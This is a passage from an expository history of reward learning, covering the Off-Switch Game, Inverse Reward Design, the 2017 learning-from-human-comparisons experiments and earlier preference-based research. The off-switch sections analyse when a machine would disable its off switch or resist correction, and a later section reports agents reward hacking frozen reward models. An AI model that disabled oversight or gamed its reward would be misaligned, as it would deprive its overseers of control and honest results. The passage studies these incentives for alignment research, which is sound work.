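The theory's best-known result concerns a machine that a person may want to turn off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has some reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The same four people wrote the CIRL paper, but Abbeel now listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as affiliations.

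In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can act immediately, without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also *defer*, which means telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot defers, she allows the action if it is good for her and switches the robot off if it is bad. There is a 60% chance that the action is good, with an average value of 30, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than if the robot acted at once or switched itself off. It is worth 8 more than acting at once because she prevents a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

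Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, if the human knows what the action is worth to her and chooses rationally, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the robot learns about θ from the human's decision before it acts, whereas the robot in the staples example acted after the human had finished, so it could learn nothing more from her and its uncertainty had no effect on what it did.

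### When the robot should not defer

The result depends on the human making good decisions. Suppose she chooses wrongly with a fixed probability, regardless of the stakes. Each error either blocks a good action or permits a bad one, so in the example above the value of deferring becomes 18 minus 26 times the error rate. If she errs more than about 31% of the time, deferring is worth less than 10, the value of acting at once.

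A more confident robot tolerates far less human error. If it believes the action is worth between −2 and +22, the average is still 10, but harm is unlikely and would be slight, so the human has little to prevent. Deferring to her is then better only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain of the value, any chance of human error makes deferring the wrong choice. A machine that is certain but mistaken therefore has no incentive to accept correction from an imperfect human, and this is the case people worry about most.

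Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have an example in which ignoring the switch is right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child a big red off button. They also derive a formula for a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

σ² × (how strongly her decisions respond to the value of the action) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

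The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. The second is what the robot would lose if it were overruled by someone whose decisions carried no information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

It also matters that the game assumes no penalty for waiting and makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another source, its best plan might be to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide.

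A designer also cannot make the machine safe simply by making it as unsure as possible. A robot that gives too little weight to what it learns about its customer has a stronger reason to defer, but it does less for the customer. It is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. Since most useful machines have many possible actions, the loss could be large in practice.

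### Inverse Reward Design

The robot in the Off-Switch Game learns from a person's decision. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied the same reasoning to the reward function that a programmer writes. They listed behaviours that researchers already used as evidence about rewards, including demonstrations, an operator's control signals and answers to comparison questions. They argued that writing a reward function is another such behaviour, and that a robot should treat it as evidence of what the programmer meant.

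In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to cross terrain and reach a target. She expects dirt and grass but doesn't think of lava, so her reward function covers only dirt, grass and the target. A robot that follows this function literally may drive straight through any lava it meets, because the function doesn't reliably penalize this.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a given reward function if a robot following it would do well, by her true standards, *in the environment she had in mind*. The robot uses this assumption to infer her true reward function from the one she wrote. It gives more probability to a candidate if following the written reward in training would have done well by that candidate's standards. Training contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava severely and one that ignores it would have led to identical behaviour there. The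 robot therefore gives them equal weight, and ends up fairly confident about grass and dirt but very unsure about lava.

A robot that is unsure about lava may still drive into it if it maximises its average reward, because it then treats lava as having some middling value. This is the same problem as in the staples example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It samples plausible reward functions and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

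They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and measured how often the robot touched lava. In one version, lava was a new type of ground. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings in the test, and one registered lava as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings or the output of a classifier trained on the three safe types of ground. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence avoided lava better than those that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did much worse in the classifier version, partly because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

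The experiment tests the reasoning more than the assumption about designers, because the researchers chose the reward functions at random or fixed them in advance instead of having people write them. The researchers acknowledge that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even "a giant pot of gold". They expected that the robot would eventually need to go back and ask the designer. The paper appeared in November 2017, five months after the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments, so it cannot have influenced them.

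### What a builder could take from the theory

An engineer who took these papers as design advice would build the kind of machine that Russell's 2022 progress report calls for, with some further guidance on how to do it. The machine would be as uncertain about what the human wants as the evidence warrants. It would learn from everything she does, including what she writes down and when she reaches for the off switch, using some model of what leads her to act as she does. It would keep learning while it worked and leave people able to intervene, because uncertainty about the reward has little effect on a machine that only maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more. The engineer would also expect users to teach the machine, and would not assume that they act as they would if they were alone.

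In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expects machines of this kind to be "more robust, controllable, and deferential" than those with fixed objectives. But the papers don't specify where the prior over human wishes should come from or which model of human error is accurate enough. They also offer no way to do the calculations for a system that reads images or writes text, and they don't explain how to train a neural network to follow their advice.

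Hadfield-Menell seems to have held a similar view. In a 2021 interview with Filan, he described CIRL as primarily an analytical tool. The original paper also presented it partly as a way to analyse the incentives of a human and a robot when only the human knows the goal.

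## The 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind experiments with human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use human judgments to train the large neural networks that reinforcement learning had come to rely on. Most of their 2017 paper describes the system they built and how well it worked, and unlike the CIRL paper, it contains no theorems.

### The problem the researchers set themselves

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which a reward function is hard to write. Most people can tell whether a table is clean, but defining cleanliness in terms of a robot's sensor readings is hard.

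Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks like these, where people can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. They also wanted non-experts to be able to use it, and they wanted it to work on large problems without taking much of anyone's time. They estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before training a modern agent this way would be practical.

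### Three processes running at once

The system has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person answers that one clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell.
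3. The reward model learns from the answers collected so far, and the agent starts using the updated model.

The agent keeps training without pausing for human feedback. According to OpenAI, it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning to do a backflip, and the person giving feedback spent less than an hour.

The first comparisons show an untrained agent moving at random. For the Atari games, the researchers collected 500 of these before the agent began to learn. They kept asking for comparisons throughout training, at a gradually falling rate, because an improving agent reaches situations missing from the reward model's training data. The reward function therefore changes while the agent learns, so the researchers chose learning algorithms that could handle this.

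The researchers also removed clues that would have let the agent learn the task without human help. They covered the score in Atari games with a black rectangle. Many simulated environments restart when a robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling is bad, so they removed those signals too.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each moment of behaviour, but the person only says which clip is better. The researchers connected these judgements to the numbers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons.

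Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted reward over each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(R) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. If the totals are 3 and 2, this is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, and the researchers rescaled the model's output before the agent used it.

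People sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. With totals of 3 and 2, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. The predicted probability never goes above 95%, no matter how far apart the totals are.

Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

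loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called it a tie, both are ½. The system discards any pair the person couldn't judge. Without the 10% allowance for random answers, the loss in the example above is 0.31 if the person chose the clip with the higher total and 1.31 if they chose the other. The allowance reduces how much one mistake distorts the model, and it matters more when the model is confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total by mistake, the loss is 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it.

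The formula assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and ignore what is likely to happen afterwards. Suppose two clips show a robot covering the same distance, but in one it is about to fall. The totals could be equal, yet most people would prefer the robot that is still steady. In the conference's published reviews, one of the three reviewers suspected that people do consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. The researchers discouraged this by telling contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

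Later evidence supports the reviewer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested the alternative assumption that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, and found that it described human choices better than summed reward did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that summed reward was still the most common assumption, partly because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

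### Three reward models and the choice of questions

The system trains three reward models on the same task. Each one learns from a different random sample of the comparisons, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. The system puts the models' outputs on a common scale and averages them, and the agent learns from the average.

The system uses disagreement among the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs where the predictions vary most. Suppose the models give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the person will prefer the left clip. Either answer would show that at least one model is badly wrong, so the pair is worth asking about. If all three predict 50%, the models agree that the choice is close, so the system is unlikely to ask about that pair.

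Christiano and colleagues called their method of choosing which comparisons to show people a crude approximation. Ideally, they wrote, the system would choose comparisons by how much it could expect to gain from each answer, but they left that to future work.

### The robot tasks

To measure success, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. They also ran the system with a program that replaced the person and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This allowed many more runs than human judges could have supported. The researchers called the program's answers *synthetic* labels.

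The first eight tasks used simulated robots, which had to run, hop, swim, reach for a point or balance a pendulum. With 700 comparisons, the system performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as an agent trained on the true reward, though its training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from about half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

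With 1,400 synthetic labels, the system did slightly better than the agent that saw the true reward. This is odd because the labels came from the true reward and contained less information than it did. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version of the paper says the cause could also have been the scale of the rewards or a training setting that encourages the agent to explore.

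The results from human feedback on these tasks are less reliable than those from synthetic feedback. Each synthetic curve averages five runs, but the researchers ran each task only once with human feedback. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because the team was short of time.

A single run is weak evidence in deep reinforcement learning. Matthew Rahtz, who spent eight months reproducing the system as a side project, explains why in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He had trained an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square and thought his settings worked, but when he repeated the run three times, only one succeeded.

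### The Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons per game, again in one run each, and averaged three runs for the synthetic labels. On BeamRider and Pong, an agent trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or approached one that saw the score. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent trained on synthetic labels eventually reached similar performance, but more slowly. It never reached that level on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it improved a good deal on both.

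Agents trained on human feedback usually performed as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels. They often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that the gap may have arisen because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at uneven rates, which could bunch the comparisons around a few stages of training. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game can be confusing to judge.

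In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". But the paper reports some success on Breakout, where agents trained with synthetic labels reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

Human feedback did best on Enduro, a driving game in which the player overtakes other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so it seldom earns any reward to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing, and the agent they trained beat one that used the same learning algorithm but was trained on the game's real score.

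This kind of help doesn't always work. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with human demonstrations on nine Atari games. Their contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and in some games this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human feedback beat synthetic labels in one game, did about as well in most, and was clearly worse in three.

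### New behaviours and the share of footage people saw

The method is most useful where no reward function exists, so the researchers also taught three behaviours of their own choosing. One was the backflip, which took 900 comparisons. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, in under an hour. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, so the results don't show that a novice could do the same.

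Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour using his own judgments. In the notes to his published code, he points out that a person eventually compares nearly every position a car can have on the track. The reward model might therefore have memorised the answers, and success on such a simple game is weak evidence of how well it would generalise.

The paper says people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The abstract on the conference website and DeepMind's announcement both put it at about 0.1%. The Atari settings fit the paper's figure better, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a run.

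### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic labels. The clearest failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. Leike and colleagues explained that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. If the estimates are too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations.

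Ibarz and colleagues later tested this more directly. They froze the trained reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while lowering the real score. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When people kept giving feedback, they could mark down an exploit once the agent began to use it.

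Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Random choice also did better in Rahtz's early tests, and he wondered whether choosing by disagreement selects too many strange clips and too few ordinary ones. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the technique because it was no better than random choice and slowed training.

Some evidence does favor choosing questions by disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement throughout because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues. For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that several older methods of choosing questions did worse than random choice, while methods that looked for a large gap in quality between two answers did better. A close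 comparison may be informative in principle but produce an unreliable judgment. Still, the 2017 results don't seem to have depended on disagreement, which was the only way the system used uncertainty about the reward when deciding what to do.

The researchers also tested comparisons against scores by giving the reward model the true total reward of each clip, which is more information than a comparison contains. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better. Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks made each comparison much less useful. Clips shorter than a second or two saved the judges little time, since they still needed a moment to understand what they were seeing.

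### The claim of scale

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had used the same basic approach to learning from comparisons, and wrote that "our key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". They also claimed the first evidence that this could be done economically. The paper relates the method to CIRL in a short paragraph but doesn't present that connection as a contribution.

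The economic claim is based on a short calculation for Atari. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A day's training on a rented machine cost about $25. The researchers argued that since people's time now cost about as much as computing, reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. These figures cover one run and exclude the failed attempts that came before it. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing before his version worked.

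Two of the three conference reviewers thought the contribution was small. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work that involved no major difficulties, and another called it "rather incremental". The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. The two critics largely agreed with the researchers about what was new but considered it less important.

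Rahtz's experience suggests that the scaling was harder than the critics thought. He had the finished paper to work from and expected the project to take three months. One error in how he rescaled the rewards and images held him up for a couple of months, during which the reward model's accuracy looked fine but the agent learned nothing.

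## Earlier academic research on learning from human ratings and comparisons

Most of the 2017 paper's method already appears in older work, which is consistent with its main contribution being scale, although no single earlier paper contains all of it. The parts come mainly from research groups in Texas, Paris and Oregon. None of these groups used the theory of assistance games, because it did not exist yet.

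### TAMER and live approval

Before TAMER, people had already trained software by giving it rewards. Cobot, a program in an online text world, used ordinary reinforcement learning to learn from rewards that several of its users gave it. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) instead trained a model to predict the reward a human would give, so the agent could carry on after the human had stopped watching.

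The trainer watches the agent and can signal approval or disapproval after each action. The system learns to predict the trainer's score from how the action changed the situation. It ignores moments when the trainer gives no signal, since the trainer may be content to let the agent continue. The agent then predicts the score of every available action and takes the one with the highest score.

TAMER's agent does not add up future rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the long-term effects of each action. For example, a person who dislikes a move in Tetris because it leaves an awkward gap has done the planning for the agent. For this reason, they said their algorithm should not be seen as reinforcement learning. TAMER therefore includes the first step of RLHF, learning a model of human judgments, but not the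 second, using a separate algorithm to train a policy against that model.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece would land, using 22 features of the board such as the height of each column. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest program that learned without a human needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, and others played at random for their first hundred games or more. But some of those programs eventually did far better, and one reached about 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone mainly blamed the simple way the agent updated its model, not the trainers.

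The following year, Knox and Stone (2009) reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that lay users could train agents in two domains. Their instructions to the Tetris trainers allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment.

Knox and Stone knew that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move rated highly in the first game may be rated poorly in the third. The system therefore had to give more weight to recent ratings. Comparisons are less affected, because a judge who has become stricter can still say which of two attempts is better.

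### Rankings of whole demonstrations

Swarm robotics, in which many small robots work together, led Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) to use comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing how each robot should behave. Nobody can then write the reward function for a single robot or demonstrate the right behaviour, so the researchers relied on an expert's judgments instead.

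Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. The system fits a scoring rule that agrees with the rankings.
4. The robot tries out new policies by itself and picks one that scores well and differs from those the expert has seen.

The scoring rule applies to a whole demonstration. The system groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into types of situation, then scores a demonstration by a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each type. It looks for small weights that put each preferred demonstration at least one point ahead of the one it was preferred to, with a penalty for any ranking it can't satisfy.

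Suppose there are only two types of situation, open floor and touching a wall. In one demonstration, the robot spends 70% of its time on open floor and 30% touching a wall. In another, it spends 20% on open floor and 80% touching a wall. The expert prefers the first. The smallest weights that separate the two by one point are +1 for open floor and −1 for touching a wall, which give scores of 0.4 and −0.6. A policy that spends 90% of its time on open floor would score 0.8, so the robot can identify it as promising without asking anyone.

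This screening saves the expert work. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when it searched using the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score. Akrour and colleagues reported that the learned score made learning about ten times faster on a harder task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together. The "expert" in these experiments was a fixed rule, such as one that preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal.

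A few rankings are consistent with many sets of weights. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses this uncertainty to choose which demonstration to show the expert next. For each candidate, the system estimates the average score of the demonstration the expert would prefer between that candidate and the best one so far.

Suppose the best demonstration so far is worth 5. A safe candidate is worth 6 under every set of weights that fits the rankings, and a risky one is worth 10 under half of them and 0 under the other half. The safe candidate would leave the expert with 6. With the risky one, she would get 10 half the time and otherwise reject it and keep the earlier demonstration, for an average of 7.5. The system therefore shows her the risky candidate, even though that candidate's average value is only 5.

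Berkeley's Off-Switch Game, published four years later, depends on the same arithmetic. Akrour and colleagues had adapted their calculation from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on product recommendation systems. A method that accounts for uncertainty about human preferences therefore need not have come from Berkeley.

They tested APRIL on two simulated tasks, again using fixed rules to produce the rankings. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the other, the agent chooses doses of a cancer drug over 12 months to keep both the tumour and the drug's toxicity low. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. APRIL started without one but caught up after about 15 rankings on each task. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the cancer task and seven on the car task.

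*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) allows for users' mistakes. It assumes that a user always ranks two demonstrations correctly if their difference in value exceeds some limit δ. For a smaller difference z, the probability of a correct answer is (δ + z) / 2δ, which is 75% for a limit of 2 and a difference of 1. The method treats the limit as unknown and allows it to change from one answer to the next, so that a single large mistake can't rule out the user's true preferences. The 2017 paper deals with the same problem more crudely, by allowing for random answers.

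By then the Paris group had also begun to work with physical robots. In *Programming by Feedback* they programmed a Nao, a small humanoid. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used a human expert's preferences to train an e-puck robot.

### Comparisons of short clips

Akrour and his co-authors noted at the end of their 2011 paper that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a demonstration more than the whole. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University built a method around fragments in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They argued that short clips are easier for an expert to assess than complete solutions.

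Each of their questions consists of two short clips that start from the same state. The expert picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour. The system assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, and measures how far each clip is from what that policy would have done. If the distances are d₁ and d₂, the probability that the expert prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

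where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the answers are. With σ equal to 1, as in their experiments, and distances of 2 and 3, the expert picks the closer clip 84% of the time. As in the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more likely when the two clips are nearly as good as each other.

The system starts with a prior over possible target policies. After each answer, it raises the probability of the policies that made that answer likely. It can't do this calculation exactly, so it works with a sample of plausible policies. Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of using the sample to choose questions. One draws two policies from the sample and asks about a state where they would behave differently. The other looks for the question whose answer should change the probabilities most, and takes about ten times as much computation.

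They used four simulated tasks: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving a car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and riding a bicycle. The system learned the target policy in all four. On the car task, 50 questions chosen by the second method did as well as more than 500 random ones. On the handstand, 25 random questions were enough, and on the bicycle, how the system chose its questions made little difference.

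A program answered the questions instead of people, using the same kind of formula that the learner assumed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the formula describes human judges. The method also learns a policy directly from comparisons, with no reward function at any stage, whereas RLHF fits a reward model first.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues compared their own earlier method, which used long demonstrations, with the one from Oregon, which used short clips. Long demonstrations take time to watch, and judges are more likely to rank them wrongly. Short clips avoid these problems, but someone has to know which starting states are worth showing. Wilson and colleagues had started every bicycle clip close to balance, because from most other positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does. The 2017 system took its clips from whatever the agent happened to be doing,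 so nobody had to choose starting states, but the two clips being compared usually began in different situations.

Other researchers worked on preferences without asking an expert any questions. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) simulated the outcomes of each action and learned to rank the actions by those outcomes. One of their tasks was a six-month version of the cancer problem with four possible doses. In medicine, ranking outcomes avoids having to assign a fairly arbitrary number to a patient's death. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) expanded this approach into a formal framework in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. This work helped define the field, but it contributed less to the 2017 system than the methods that ask a judge questions. Daniel and colleagues' active reward learning (2014) was closer to the 2017 system because both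 chose questions according to how uncertain the estimated reward was.

### What the 2017 paper kept and changed

| Part of the method | Akrour and colleagues, 2011–12 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | Show behaviour, collect a ranking, update the score, improve the policy | Show two clips, collect an answer, update the probabilities | Kept, but the agent goes on learning between answers |
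| What the judge sees | Whole demonstrations | Short clips from the same state | Kept short clips, usually from different states |
| What the system learns | A weighted sum over types of situation | A target policy | Changed to a neural network that scores each moment |
| How it finds a policy | Random variation and selection | Sampling of plausible policies | Changed to deep reinforcement learning |
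| How it chooses questions | Expected value of the preferred demonstration | Disagreement, or expected change in belief | Kept disagreement, in a cruder form |
| Who judges | Fixed rules | A program | Changed to people, with programs for comparison |
| Answers needed | About 15 to 40 | 25 to 50 on the easier tasks | Changed to between 700 and 5,500 from people on the standard tasks |

Using human feedback was less new in 2017 than it appears from the table. TAMER had used human trainers since 2008, and the Paris group's work with the e-puck involved a human expert. The new part in 2017 was asking non-experts for thousands of comparisons. The 2017 researchers estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but used less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

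In the Paris group's 2012 paper, the software formed its own features by grouping sensor and motor readings, and needed no knowledge of the task, so Christiano and colleagues' description of the group's features as "hand-coded" is not quite right for that paper. The bigger limitation was that the score had to be a weighted sum of those features. The group's policies were already small neural networks in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a neural network for the reward as well, and much larger networks for both.

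These changes took a lot of engineering, but the theory of assistance games explains little of the method's design. By 2014, researchers had already published the loop, the short clips, the model of human error and the use of uncertainty to choose questions. The Berkeley theory could still have given the 2017 researchers a reason to adopt the method.

### The case for a common source

Fern and Tadepalli, two of the three researchers behind the clip comparisons, also helped develop the hidden-goal model of assistance that preceded CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that model a special case of CIRL in which θ represents the goal. Fern and Tadepalli therefore worked on forerunners of both RLHF and assistance games, which could suggest that the two are branches of one research programme.

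There is little evidence for this. The version of the assistance model that the CIRL paper discusses dates from 2014, two years after the clip comparisons, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli cite no work on assistance. Their agent asks the expert questions and learns a policy, but doesn't help the expert during a task. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare CIRL with the assistance model but don't say that they started from it. The two lines of research were close enough for the same people to work on both, but this overlap doesn't show that either borrowed from the other.

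Inverse reinforcement learning is a better candidate for a common source. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as a variant of inverse optimal control, their broader term for learning from an expert's behaviour, except that the robot gives the demonstrations and the expert only comments. In 2012 they showed that the reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, like their own method, score every trajectory by a weighted sum of features. Knox and Stone's approach resembled a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which removes the reward from a task and assumes that a weighted sum of features can replace it. Abbeel later co-wrote the CIRL paper.

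So Russell's early research is connected to the 2017 paper independently of assistance games, but how much credit it deserves is debatable. The researchers in Paris and Oregon cited inverse reinforcement learning partly to explain its faults, mainly that it needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Both groups kept the aim of inferring what a person wants, and the Paris group kept some of the mathematics, but they replaced demonstrations with comparisons. Some of their tools had no connection to Russell. For example, the Oregon paper's model of noisy answers came from work on preference learning with statistical models called Gaussian processes.

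### Parallel work in 2017

Several groups were working on human feedback at about the same time as OpenAI and DeepMind, which is relevant to whether someone else would soon have taken the same step. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH (2017) trained agents on live feedback from people. According to Christiano and colleagues, it learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback, which would be impractical for Atari games. COACH therefore didn't solve the problem of how much human time training requires.

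Deep TAMER came closer to the 2017 paper's approach because it combined deep learning with a person's real-time feedback, though it used ratings rather than comparisons. Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* describes it as a successor to TAMER from engineers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin.

The third project came from Berkeley, where Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia published a method in 2017 for learning reward functions from pairwise comparisons. Dragan had co-written the CIRL paper a year earlier, so at least one of the theory's authors was also working on comparisons. This gives some support to the milder Berkeley account, that the influence came from the group's researchers rather than from the assistance game. But the comparisons paper appeared in the same year as the OpenAI and DeepMind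 experiments, which makes it an unlikely source for them, and Christiano and his co-authors do not mention it in their review of related work.

None of these projects is a clean test of what would have happened without the 2017 paper, because work published later that year could have responded to it. Still, the methods it combined were widely available. The 2017 researchers placed their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks, and listed examples from inverse reinforcement learning and imitation. Someone would probably have combined comparisons with deep reinforcement learning within a few years, even without CIRL. It is much less clear that another group would then have applied the combination to language models, as OpenAI did.

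## What the papers cite, and for what

Nearly every part of the 2017 method had been published by 2014. But researchers sometimes reinvent published work they have overlooked, so this alone doesn't show where Christiano, Leike and their co-authors got the method. Their citations are the best record from the time of what they thought they had used. They cited both the older research on preferences and the CIRL paper, so the placement and wording of each citation matter.

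### Why researchers cite earlier work

Researchers cite earlier work for at least four reasons:

- *Credit for a method.* They used someone's procedure, and they name the source where they explain their own.
- *Motive.* They point to people who have argued that a problem matters.
- *Placement.* They explain how their work relates to other work on the subject, some of which they may have found after finishing.
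- *Courtesy.* A colleague, an early reader or a reviewer expects to see a work in the list.

When a paper credits earlier work for a method, the credit is fairly direct evidence that the method came from that work. A citation that only relates the paper to a theory is much weaker evidence of influence, because the researcher may have first read about the theory after finishing the project.

Courtesy citations are hard to recognise because they usually read like citations that place a paper among earlier work. A conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought its method too similar to earlier preference-based research, and named work by Wirth from 2016. The July 2017 version of the paper had cited a 2016 paper by Wirth and others once, in a list of ten works, and the conference version cited it twice. The second citation was probably added in response to the reviewer,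 and it isn't evidence of what went into the experiments.

The researchers also thanked Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts, and the same list of ten includes a paper the two co-wrote. The paper fits the list regardless, because it is about learning a reward function from scores. An outsider can't tell whether the researchers knew of the paper before they sent out the draft.

### Credits for the method

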